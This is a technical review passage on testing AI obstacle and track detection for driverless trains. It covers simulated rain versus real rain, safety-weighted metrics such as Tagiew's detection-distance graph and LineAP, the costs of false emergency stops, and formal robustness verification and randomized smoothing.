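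Tijink and colleagues compared their simulated rain, which includes fog, reflections and puddles, with photographs of real rain from the ACDC road dataset. The table shows the AP of the DINO Teacher detector, averaged over several IoU thresholds. The simulated rain's intensity runs from 10 to 100 and has no physical unit.

| Images | All objects | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 32.2 | 5.9 | 31.0 | 57.3 |
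| Simulated rain, intensity 40 | 27.4 | 3.3 | 24.2 | 52.7 |
| Simulated rain, intensity 60 | 25.3 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 51.6 |
| Simulated rain, intensity 100 | 19.9 | 1.1 | 14.2 | 46.8 |
| Real rain | 19.1 | 3.8 | 21.5 | 41.7 |

No single intensity of simulated rain reproduces the effect of the real rain. At the highest intensity, the overall score is within a point of the score in real rain, but the AP for small objects is less than a third of the real value and the AP for large objects is five points too high. An intensity of 60 gives almost the right score for medium objects, while small objects need 40 or a little less.

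In a train's camera images, a person several hundred metres away appears small, and a car on a nearby crossing appears large. If developers chose the simulated rain intensity that matched the overall AP, their tests would overstate the harm to detection far from the train and understate it close by. However, the simulated rain was added to images from another dataset, Cityscapes, so differences in places and cameras may also affect the comparison.

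Tijink and colleagues also calculated the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares how a standard image network responds to two sets of images. Lower values mean the sets are more alike. This resembles the comparison of activations but does not use the detector under test. The FID between the clear images and the real rainy ones was 118. Light simulated rain reduced it to 99, but the heaviest simulated rain raised it to 165.

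The setting with the most realistic overall AP therefore produced images that were less like real rain than the clear images were. A simulation like this could meet the first railway requirement and fail the second. Tijink and colleagues suggest that the FID is high because the real photographs include few examples of very heavy rain, and because many show drops on the lens, which their method does not simulate.

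Simulated tests can also exaggerate the benefit of retraining. After Tremblay and colleagues retrained YOLOv2 on physics-based simulated rain, its mAP rose by 10.6 points (from 20.4 to 31.0) in simulated rain of 200 mm an hour, but by only 3.4 points (from 16.3 to 19.7) in real rain. They call their improvements on real images "quite modest".

Tijink and colleagues found that adding simulated rain to training images did not consistently help their detector in real rain. Segmentation improved more, and in one network the IoU in real rain rose by 0.10 for roads and 0.13 for pavements. Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 claim that gains on artificial corruptions carry over to natural distortions therefore holds only partly for rain.

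Another approach is to base the severity of the simulation on measurements from real photographs. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), which tested 26 models that count people in crowds, kept the contrast and colour saturation of its simulated rain, and the brightness and saturation of its simulated snow, within the ranges found in real images of that weather. This avoids unrealistically strong effects, but an image with realistic overall contrast can still lose contrast in the wrong places, such as on nearby objects instead of distant ones.

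On three of the four datasets, the most accurate model on clean images was not the most accurate on images with simulated corruptions. Hasan and Peng don't claim that the new ranking would hold in real weather. They call the benchmark a "controlled stress test" and warn that the simulation may affect some models more than others. A narrow lead in simulated rain is therefore a poor reason for a railway to choose one detector over another.

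### The virtual test field in safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project planned to test its perception system mainly in simulation. A 2025 final report by Reinel, Beier and colleagues at DIN, the German standards institute, describes a "Virtual Testfield" built to simulate realistic scenarios and evaluate the AI's robustness, and an accompanying test strategy. TIB, the German national library of science and technology, holds this report and final reports by other project partners.

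According to Siemens Mobility, the partners wanted to show how a safety demonstration could work in principle, not to produce a complete one. They chose two tasks, detecting people on the track and detecting objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers. The first version dealt only with detecting people in ideal conditions. The project later needed three more months, partly because the data for testing its methods arrived late.

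Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg contributed a software library that reads a digital description of the ODD and links it to the test metrics. The partners used it to analyse how much of the ODD the tests covered, how well segmentation worked and where errors occurred. Developers can use such a link to detect automatically, for example, that they have no scenario for rain at night or that the IoU is low whenever the track curves in fog. The university also had to adapt its methods to the different data formats and interfaces in the simulation.

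Better coverage does not make the simulated rain more realistic, and safe.trAIn could not rule out problems with its synthetic data. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, methods for measuring the reality gap exist and the project had worked out a theoretical argument for dealing with it, but in 2025 they knew of no publication that had sufficiently demonstrated that the gap was absent. Without that evidence, a good result in the virtual test field does not by itself show that the system would work in real bad weather.

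This evidence is easier to collect on railways than on roads, because trains pass the same places on the same tracks every day. An operator could record a line in dry weather and again in measured rain, add simulated rain of the same intensity to the dry recordings, and compare the network's scores and activations place by place. This would remove the differences in location that complicate the road studies. The method would work for rails, signals and masts, but comparisons with people on the track would still need a closed test site.

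## Which perception errors matter most to a moving train?

In fog, a detector might lose ten points of AP because it misses people standing well back on a platform, or because it detects a car on a level crossing too late for the train to stop. The second error is more dangerous, but the drop in AP is the same. Researchers have proposed several scores that account for the consequences of errors, including one by Tagiew designed for trains on open track.

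### What IoU and AP leave out

AP scores detections in single images, so it does not measure how early the software reacts as a train approaches an obstacle. Suppose two detectors each process ten images of a car stranded on the line, taken every 100 m from 1,000 m to 100 m away.

| | Distances at which it finds the car | Recall | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 500, 400, 300, 200 and 100 m | 0.5 | 500 m |
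| Detector 2 | 700, 600, 400, 200 and 100 m | 0.5 | 700 m |

A train travelling at 130 km/h needs 652 m to stop under the assumptions used earlier. It would stop in time with detector 2 and hit the car with detector 1, although both have the same recall.

IoU also ignores the direction of an error. Tagiew warns that IoU in the flat camera image could mislead developers, and that even a three-dimensional version would have to weight errors by direction. Suppose a person occupies a square metre of ground and the system places them half a metre from their true position, either along the track or across it. In both cases the two squares share 0.5 m² and together cover 1.5 m², so the IoU is 0.33. The error along the track hardly affects braking, but the sideways error can place the person outside the space the train needs, in which case the train would not brake at all.

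On a curve, an error in distance also shifts an object's estimated position sideways relative to the track. If the curve has a radius of 1 km and the system overestimates the distance to an object 300 m away by 10 m, it places the object about 1.5 m to the side of its true position relative to the track. Errors of this size are realistic. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports distance errors of up to roughly 10% for a stereo camera at ranges up to 100 m, in a trial of automatic stabling (parking a train in a yard). Lidar was accurate to within 1 m over the same range.

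### The harm done by late detection

From European and German accident statistics, Tagiew estimates that trains hitting people make up roughly 70% of fatal railway accidents in the EU, and trains hitting cars another 24%. For a car, the outcome depends on how much the train has slowed down. If the train starts braking at distance *d*, its speed at impact is

*u* = √(*v*² − 2*ad*)

where *v* is its original speed and *a* its deceleration. Following a German standard, Tagiew assumes that the car's driver dies if the train is travelling faster than 40 km/h at impact. He also assumes that the driver can hear the horn from up to 350 m away and may be able to get out. The table applies his formulas to a train at 130 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² and sounds its horn as soon as it detects the car.

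| Distance at detection | Speed at impact | Warning time for the car's driver |
|---|---|---|
| 652 m | 0 km/h | 26 s |
| 600 m | 37 km/h | 18 s |
| 500 m | 63 km/h | 14 s |
| 400 m | 81 km/h | 12 s |
| 300 m | 96 km/h | 10 s |
| 200 m | 108 km/h | 6 s |

The system must detect the car at about 590 m to bring the impact speed below 40 km/h. Extra detection range reduces the impact speed most at long distances. Detecting the car at 600 m instead of 500 m lowers the impact speed by 26 km/h, while detecting it at 300 m instead of 200 m lowers it by only about 13 km/h. An average over test images doesn't reflect this difference.

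The same standard treats every collision with a person on foot as fatal, so slowing down helps only if it gives the person time to get away. This assumption is pessimistic. Tagiew notes that moving trains accidentally killed or seriously injured 695 people in the EU in 2021, and 36.5% of them survived.

The table can also show the effect of fog. Suppose a detector finds 95% of stranded cars by the time they are 700 m away in clear air, 500 m in thin fog and 200 m in dense fog. If a train travelling at 130 km/h detects a car at these distances, it stops in time in clear air but hits the car at 63 km/h in thin fog and 108 km/h in dense fog. Dense fog makes the collision more violent and cuts the warning time from 14 to 6 seconds, but in this model the impact in thin fog is already fast enough to kill the car's driver. If the test images showed only cars within 200 m, the detector's score might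 not fall in thin fog.

A railway can also convert a detection distance into a speed limit. With the same brakes and no delay, a train can stop within 500 m from 114 km/h and within 200 m from 72 km/h. A railway cannot derive a speed limit in this way from AP or from mPC, the average over corruptions.

### Tagiew's metric

Tagiew proposes replacing the question "What share of the obstacles does the system detect?" with "By what distance has it detected *X*% of them?" His metric is a graph with two axes:

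- The horizontal axis shows the distance by which the system has detected *X*% of the obstacles it approaches. An obstacle that it never detects counts as detected on contact, at 0 m.
- The vertical axis shows the number of false alarms per hour, on a logarithmic scale.

If developers lower the confidence required for an alarm, the system detects obstacles from further away but also raises more false alarms. Plotting detection distance against false alarms for each setting gives a curve, much like a precision-recall curve.

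The choice of *X* greatly affects the measured distance. Suppose a train approaches 20 obstacles, and its system detects ten of them by 720 m, 19 by 480 m and the last one at 90 m. The system's distance is 720 m for *X* = 50, 480 m for *X* = 95 and 90 m for *X* = 100. From 130 km/h, the train could not stop in time for at least one obstacle in twenty, although the median would suggest that it could. A safety case therefore needs a high value of *X*.

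Tagiew illustrates the metric with two hypothetical systems, A and B. In the car scenario, B must allow ten times as many false alarms as A to give the same protection. But at settings that permit more false alarms, B detects obstacles from further away than A. He concludes that A could be better for controlling the brakes and B for the horn, because a horn can warn people on foot beyond the braking distance and a false blast matters less than unnecessary braking. He drew both systems' curves by intuition, so they show how to read the graph but aren't evidence of how real systems perform.

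Many published results give only a detection range. CORDIS's *Improving autonomous object detection systems for trains*, an article from the EU's research information service, reports that the SMART2 project's demonstrator detected obstacles at "well over two kilometres". That figure is for three subsystems together, two of which stood beside the track. In the stabling trial, Europe's Rail measured ranges of about 50–70 m for people and 70–90 m for trains and buffer stops, by day and in good visibility. Braking at 1 m/s², a train travelling at 36 km/h can stop within 50 m, which may be enough in a yard. In Tagiew's terms, a range alone is an incomplete result, since a detector can extend its range by raising more false alarms.

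### What became of the proposal

Tagiew asked developers and railways to send him measurements and suggested limits. A year later, in *Performance Metric for Horn and Brake Automation on Mainline Trains*, Tagiew and Klotz (2024) presented a version that focuses on missed obstacles. They still called it "preliminary" and promised a full analysis of the feedback later.

In July 2025, DIN published DIN SPEC 91516, a specification on using human performance to set requirements for AI in trains (DIN, 2025). Distance to the obstacle is one of the measures it covers, along with reaction time, time to collision, the rate of avoided accidents, and the probability of failure on demand or per hour.

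Each of these measures fails in some situations. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, point out that distance does not suit obstacles that appear suddenly. If a person steps off a platform 50 m ahead, even a perfect system detects them at 50 m. Time to arrival depends heavily on speed, and reaction time is hard to measure when nobody knows exactly when the obstacle came into view. Tagiew and Balaji prefer reaction time for their simulator experiments, in which obstacles appeared at a set distance.

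In RAIL-BENCH, the newest railway benchmark, Bätz and colleagues score object detectors by AP rather than by Tagiew's metric. One practical reason may be that AP needs only separate labelled images, while Tagiew's metric needs data from complete approaches to obstacles and from many hours of driving on clear track.

### The cost of a false emergency stop

A train cannot run if its perception system constantly reports obstacles. Tagiew calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and the harder one computationally, because the track ahead is almost always clear and the software has many chances to report an obstacle that isn't there. On many mainline trains, an emergency stop cannot be interrupted once it has begun. If the detector mistakes a shadow for an obstacle for a fraction of a second, it can therefore stop the train, delay those behind it and damage the vehicles.

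He cites a limit of one false emergency stop per 10,000 hours from KOMPAS, an earlier German project. For the horn, he suggests a limit of one false blast per 100 hours, since these mostly annoy people who live near the line. At these rates, a train that runs 5,000 hours a year would make one false emergency stop every two years and sound its horn needlessly 50 times a year. A fleet of 200 such trains would make 100 false emergency stops a year.

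These limits are very strict when converted to errors per image. At ten images a second, software processes 36,000 images an hour, so the braking limit permits one false emergency stop in 360 million images. The 500 test images in RAIL-BENCH are too few to show whether a detector meets that limit.

Precision on such a benchmark also poorly predicts the share of stops that would be justified. The RAIL-BENCH images average 3.5 people each, whereas a train spends most of its time on empty track. Suppose a train meets one real obstacle in 1,000 hours and always detects it. At 10⁻² false alarms per hour, it raises ten false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 9%. At 10⁻⁴ per hour, precision is 91%.

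The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems*, by contrast, recommends putting recall first in braking decisions because a missed fault is more dangerous than a false alarm. But that comparison doesn't settle how many false alarms a railway should accept to avoid one miss. False stops are also a safety risk because hard braking can injure standing passengers, and Thomas and Conrad list avoiding them among the safety goals.

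A railway can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. In the stabling trial, Europe's Rail had the train slow down for a detection in a protection zone and stop only for a person in or very near the track area. A false detection beside the line then slows the train without stopping it. On a fast train, however, braking gently at first uses up distance that the emergency brake may need.

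Tagiew also expects trains to carry impact sensors. If a train reaches the place where an obstacle was reported and the sensors register no impact, that could help show the alarm was false. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out initial requirements for such a system. The sensors cannot prevent the false stop, but they might let the train set off again sooner. They are also the last resort when the cameras miss an obstacle, because there is no driver on board to feel the impact.

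### Errors in locating the rails

A perfect object detector is of little use if the system looks for obstacles on the wrong track. The usual scores for rail detection set a limit in pixels on how far a predicted rail may be from the true one. Bätz and colleagues object that this makes the test strictest close to the camera and most lenient far away, where a train most needs accuracy. An error of 10 pixels is about 2 cm on the ground where the track appears 800 pixels wide, but about 80 cm where it appears 20 pixels wide.

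LineAP therefore ties the limit to the width of the track in the image:

Δ*d* = max(*α* × *t*, Δ*d*min)

Here *t* is the track width in pixels at that height in the image, *α* is the permitted fraction of it and Δ*d*min is a lower bound. The software estimates *t* by measuring the distance between the rails at ten heights and fitting a straight line to the results.

The lower bound, which is 5 pixels for LineAP, loosens the rule for distant track. With *α* = 0.1 and a track 20 pixels wide, the permitted error is 5 pixels instead of 2, or about 40 cm on the ground instead of 16 cm. Without the bound, predictions would have to be more precise than an annotator could be.

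LineAP scores each rail in segments 2% of the image width long, while ChamferAP compares 50 points on each rail and scores the rail as a whole. Bätz and colleagues apply the track-width rule to both metrics.

Suppose a network correctly traces the first eight of a rail's ten segments, but strays onto the neighbouring track at a set of points for the last two. LineAP counts eight correct segments, two false ones and two missed ones, so precision and recall are both 0.8. ChamferAP counts the entire rail as correct or incorrect, depending on the distance limit. Neither measure gives extra weight to the last two segments, even though errors there could make the train monitor the wrong track.

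LineAP also gives distant track little weight because its segments have a fixed length in pixels. Suppose a camera is 3 m above the rails on straight, level track, with an image 4,000 pixels wide and a focal length of 3,000 pixels. All the track beyond about 110 m then fits into the 80 pixels below the horizon, the length of one segment. A network could draw the rails badly from there to the stopping point at 652 m with very little effect on its LineAP score. A longer lens would spread the distant track over more segments.

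The table compares the three networks that Bätz and colleagues fine-tuned on their railway images. It includes two older measures from road research. CULane widens each line into a strip and calculates the IoU of the strips, while TuSimple checks the line's position at fixed rows of the image. Each figure is an average over several distance limits, and the best figures are in bold.

| Network | LineAP | ChamferAP | CULane | TuSimple |
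|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLinO | **59.2** | 21.5 | 42.0 | 61.8 |
| CLRNet | 55.9 | **34.9** | **49.6** | 61.9 |
| PINet | 50.2 | 32.5 | 41.3 | **62.6** |

Each of the three networks comes first on at least one measure. YOLinO's results on LineAP and ChamferAP contrast because it has trouble joining short pieces of rail, a task it leaves to a later step. The TuSimple metric barely separates the networks, and it ignores predicted rails that have no true rail nearby, so a network could predict a track that doesn't exist without lowering its score.

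ChamferAP is the more relevant of the two railway measures for identifying the train's own track, while LineAP is more useful for locating errors along a rail that has already been identified, for example from a digital map. Bätz and colleagues report both measures and their average, on which CLRNet ranks first. A railway that needs one of these abilities much more than the other should ignore the average.

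### Safety-weighted metrics from road research

Road researchers have made similar criticisms of the standard scores. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) argues that the usual measures treat all objects as equally relevant, which casts doubt on the way developers choose detectors for self-driving cars. One remedy is to give each object a weight. In its simplest form, weighted recall is

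Σ weights of the objects detected / Σ weights of all objects

*Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) bases an object's weight on how close it is, whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and how soon they would collide. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) also considers the object's size and the damage a collision could do, and combines all the factors into a single score. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together because a lane error can change which objects are dangerous, as a track error can for a train.

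The weights themselves do not transfer to trains. In an example from *Object criticality for safer navigation*, the distance factor is zero beyond 30 m. A train at 130 km/h covers 30 m in less than a second, so the factor would be above zero only for objects the train can no longer avoid.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, replace weights with physical quantities. For a missed object, they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object is stationary, this is

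*a* = *v*² / 2(*R* − *vt*)

where *R* is the distance to the object and *t* is the reaction time. The score for a miss is the highest value of *a* while the object remains undetected. For a phantom object, they multiply the average braking it would call for by the time it lasts, which gives the speed lost for nothing.

In one study of three perception pipelines on two road datasets, 65–93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for a critical error. The number of errors could also be misleading. On one dataset, CenterPoint reported more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its phantoms would have caused about a third less speed loss in total because they did not last as long.

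Both measures would need changes for a train. Kaul and colleagues class a miss as safe if the car would have to brake at less than 2 m/s². A train that can brake at only 1 m/s² could still hit the object. They also penalise phantoms that last, but if a train's emergency brake stays on until it stops, a one-second phantom that triggers the brake stops the train just as a twenty-second one does. The approach still suits railways well, because engineers can put a train's own braking curve into the formula.

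### Are the weights just another choice?

A sceptic could object that a weighted score only reflects the opinions of whoever set the weights. The invented example below compares two detectors, C and D, on 30 people on the track, ten in each distance range.

| | Found under 200 m | Found at 200–600 m | Found over 600 m | Plain recall | Weights 3, 2, 1 | Weights 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
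| C | 10 | 7 | 2 | 0.63 | **0.77** | 0.50 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 6 | **0.70** | 0.73 | **0.67** |

C scores best when the weights favour near objects, as in road research, and D scores best by a wide margin when they favour distant ones. D is probably better for a fast train, but for a train leaving a station at 30 km/h the people within 200 m matter most, so no fixed set of weights can suit both.

Established measures of criticality showed similar disagreement when tested on pedestrians in simulated road accidents. Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) compared six of them in *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, noting that there is no standard definition of a critical object. Time to collision identified 3% of the critical pedestrians, and almost all the pedestrians it flagged were critical. Time to accident,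 which runs from the start of an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, identified 97%, but only 9% of the pedestrians it flagged were critical. A model trained on the data did much better across all types of road user, with precision and recall both above 0.9. But the researchers generated the labels themselves, from existing measures and possible paths of movement, so the scores show how well the model's output matches their definition of "critical", without testing whether that definition is sound.

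Almost everyone near a railway line would also count as critical under their definition. A pedestrian is critical if the area they could reach on foot, assuming a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, overlaps the vehicle's possible path. A train needs 36 seconds to stop from 130 km/h, and a person could walk about 100 m in that time.

Scoring errors by physical quantities is less arbitrary, but the results still depend on the choice of filter and dataset. Kaul and colleagues first filter out objects that cannot collide with the self-driving car. One filter lets through 98% of the missed objects and a stricter one only 2%. With the lenient filter, about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical on one dataset were not in the self-driving car's path. When AB3DMOT and CenterPoint were ranked by speed lost to phantom objects, their order also reversed on the second dataset. Kaul and colleagues recommend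 using their scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety. A train's path is much easier to predict than a car's, so the choice of filter should matter less on a railway, provided that the system has identified the right track.

The objection also applies to plain recall and AP, because counting every object equally is itself a choice of weights, which few railway engineers would defend. People do not weight objects equally either. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) asked participants to rate a simulated person detector on railway images. She had told them that the detector's only task was to find people and that it could not assess danger, but their ratings still depended most on where people were relative to the tracks. Human auditors may therefore apply their own weights without stating them.

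Reporting separate results is one way to keep the choice visible. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) divides objects into those that pose an imminent risk of collision, those that could collide with the vehicle, and all others, and calculates recall for each group. Someone still has to decide where the boundaries lie, but good recall for harmless objects cannot hide poor recall for dangerous ones. Tagiew's graph similarly shows detection distance and false alarms separately, so the railway can decide how many unnecessary horn blasts to accept for each life saved.

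National authorities may answer such questions differently. Yan and Bengtsson note that authorities may already set different minimum obstacle sizes for level-crossing detectors, depending on local risks and procedures. Each authority should fix its weights before the test, like the thresholds discussed earlier, because the choice can decide whether C or D ranks higher.

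## Can robustness against the worst case be tested or proved?

A corruption benchmark applies the same fog and noise to every network and averages the results. It cannot show how badly a particular network could fail, because random disturbances may almost never produce the change that harms it most. Researchers look for such changes by searching for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the network gets them wrong. Some also try to prove that no change below a certain size is harmful.

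### Average and worst case

Suppose *f* is a network, *x* an image, *y* the correct answer and *δ* a change to the image. The loss *L* is a number that grows with the network's error. The two quantities are

average loss = mean of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over random changes *δ*

worst-case loss = maximum of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over all permitted changes *δ*

The worst-case effect of a small change to an image can be much larger than the effect of random noise of the same size. A very simple network might multiply each of 10,000 pixel values by either 0.01 or −0.01, add up the results and answer "rail" if the total is above zero. For one image the total is 0.5. If every pixel value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every pixel value changes by 0.01 in the most harmful direction, the effects add up to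 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the total falls to −0.5. A test with random noise would practically never find this failure.

Testers have to define which changes they permit, usually by setting a limit *ε* on the size of *δ*, measured by a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. With an L∞ limit of 8/255, every value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the total change to the image.

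Researchers most often study local robustness. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) defines this as a network giving the correct class for every image within *ε* of a given one. A proof covers all of these images, whereas a test checks one at a time.

### Three metrics

| Metric | Meaning | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | Share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a search for harmful changes up to *ε* | Too high, if the search missed some |
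| Smallest successful perturbation | Size of the smallest harmful change found for an image | Too large, if a smaller one exists |
| Certified radius | Size below which a proof rules out any harmful change | Too small, because proofs use cautious estimates |

The true limit for an image therefore lies between its certified radius and the smallest harmful change that anyone has found. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least *ε*.

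These metrics were designed for networks that give one answer per image. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) extends them to any score for which higher is better, such as IoU. The worst-case score is the lowest that any permitted change to the image could cause. A railway could then set a minimum for a track detector's worst-case IoU, as it can for the measured IoU in fog.

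Robustness can be proved for small images, but with a considerable loss of accuracy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the following results for networks trained specifically to make proofs possible. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has slightly larger ones in 200.

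| Images and L∞ limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training for the larger limit on CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on unaltered images by 26 points.

Ordinary robustness benchmarks can also include attacks. Zhuo and colleagues score driving networks by IoU under three attacks and seven natural disturbances. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because fog, for example, is the same for every network, whereas these attacks depend on the network under test. A high IoU under attack may mean that the network is robust or only that the search for an attack was poor.

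### A proof with two neurons

Formal verification tools calculate what a network could output for a set of inputs. The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the lowest and highest possible values of each number through the network.

Consider a network that looks at two neighbouring pixels with brightness *x*₁ and *x*₂ on a scale from 0 to 1. It has two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

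*h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁)

The final score is *s* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.2, and the network outputs "rail" if *s* is above zero. For a bright rail beside darker gravel, with *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = 0.3, the neurons output 1.1 and 0.7, so *s* = 0.2. The table shows the possible values if each pixel can change by up to *ε*.

| | *ε* = 0.04 | *ε* = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
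| *x*₂ | 0.26 to 0.34 | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| *h*₁ | 0.98 to 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.28 |
| *h*₂ | 0.66 to 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.76 |
| *s* | 0.04 to 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.44 |

For *ε* = 0.04, the score stays above zero, which proves that no permitted change can alter the answer. For *ε* = 0.06, the method is inconclusive because its lower bound is −0.04. That bound combines the lowest *h*₁, which needs *x*₁ = 0.64, with the highest *h*₂, which needs *x*₁ = 0.76, and one pixel cannot have both values at once.

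A tool can often settle such a case by splitting the range. If *x*₁ lies between 0.64 and 0.70, *s* is at least 0.92 − 0.70 − 0.2 = 0.02. If it lies between 0.70 and 0.76, *s* is at least 1.04 − 0.76 − 0.2 = 0.08. Both are above zero, so the network is also robust for *ε* = 0.06. Throughout this range, *s* equals *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.2, which reaches zero only when both pixels change by 0.1. Without splitting, interval bounds can certify only limits below 0.05, half the true value.

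In larger networks, many neurons may output zero for some permitted inputs and a positive number for others. Each such neuron doubles the number of cases, so twenty give about a million. The best tools in the 2026 competition combine splitting with linear bounds, which reduce the number of splits by accounting for how different neurons depend on the same input.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a method for using such proofs. Developers have to define the set of inputs, state the property they want to prove and choose a formal method that suits the network. The property might be stability, meaning that the output stays the same throughout the set, or sensitivity, which concerns how much the output varies. The standard doesn't specify how large *ε* should be for a train, so the railway has to choose a value and justify it.

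### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for much larger networks because it needs no analysis of their neurons. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and gives the most common answer. This combination of network, noise and vote is called the smoothed network.

A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a large majority. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation *σ*, and the winning class has a probability *p* above one half, no change can alter the smoothed network's answer if its L2 size is below

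*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The software cannot know *p* exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from the votes. The table shows the radius for *σ* = 0.25 if every copy gives the same answer and the bound on *p* has 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on *p* | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
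| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky sample produced too high a bound. It isn't the probability that the train misses someone or that the network's answer was wrong in the first place. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed network, so the train would have to run the underlying network many times on every camera image.

This is far too slow for segmentation at present. Massena and colleagues ran a smoothing method called SegCertify on street scenes of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It certified 83.1% of pixels as correct for an L2 limit of 0.1, but needed about 62 seconds per image. A train at 130 km/h travels more than 2 km in that time.

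Their own method takes about 0.1 seconds and certified 81.8%. They build the network so that a change to the image can never cause a larger change in the output scores. Each pixel then has a threshold, which is the smallest change to the image that could alter the pixel's class. In the worst case, someone uses the whole permitted change on the pixels with the lowest thresholds. Suppose three pixels have thresholds of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.12, and the L2 limit is 0.1. The squares of the first two thresholds add up to 0.0025, which is within the squared limit of 0.01, but the squares of all three add up to 0.0169, so at most two of the pixels can change class.

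A certified figure of 81.8%, like ordinary pixel accuracy, would not show that a train can find its track, because all the rail pixels could be among the other 18.2%. The guarantee for a single class can also be weak. For a network that marks polyps in images from inside the body, Massena and colleagues could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels at the same limit of 0.1.

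### How large a network can tools verify?

The only detector Ladner and colleagues describe is a cut-down YOLOv2 that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The task is to prove that at least one box still marks the same object, with enough confidence, after any permitted change. The best tool proved this in 66 of 72 cases and left six undecided. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same small detector, so this benchmark did not grow in a year.

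The 2026 results also include some much larger networks. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties let only a single pixel change. For a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million input values, about as many as in a 640 by 640 colour image, tools settled all six cases by finding a counterexample, which is much easier than a proof because one bad input is enough. The number of parameters is a poor guide to what tools can prove, because the size of the permitted change and the number of pixels that may change also matter.

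Massena and colleagues note that the competitions have included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. They certify a much larger network, but only because they designed it to be certifiable, so a railway could not apply the method to a track detector it already has.

Detectors pose another problem because their boxes can move. *VerifIoU* (2024) describes how to carry intervals through the IoU formula. In the earlier example of a box 20 pixels wide, a proof that the box can shift sideways by at most 5 pixels would also prove an IoU of at least 0.6. The method handles a network that draws a single box around an airport runway. It does not yet cover detectors such as YOLO, or the step in which they discard duplicate boxes. The paper also leaves open at what distance from the runway the box should be stable, and a railway would have to answer the same question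 for people and cars on the line.

A train's reaction depends on several networks, and proofs about combinations of networks are still at an early stage. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) applies one method to a driving rule that links two six-layer networks, one to select the car's action and one to detect objects.

Proofs can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from the tool NeuralSAT, and one from the winner, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, although computers round their results. Other tools analyse the program code itself, including the rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the share of tasks they solved fell below 10% for whole networks. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions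 to require proofs that another program can check. Such proofs would also be better evidence for a safety case.

### Why a proof about pixels says little about fog

IFA describes disturbances as a spectrum from microscopic noise to changes in an image's meaning. Current proofs mostly cover the microscopic end. An L2 change of 0.1, spread evenly over a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, moves each value by about a seventieth of one brightness step. Fog of brightness 0.8 that lets half the light through raises a pixel's brightness from 0.2 to 0.5, a change of 76 steps.

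Raising *ε* until the allowed changes include fog does not solve the problem. In the two-pixel example, a limit of 0.2 allows both pixels to have a brightness of 0.5. The rail is then invisible, so no network could pass.

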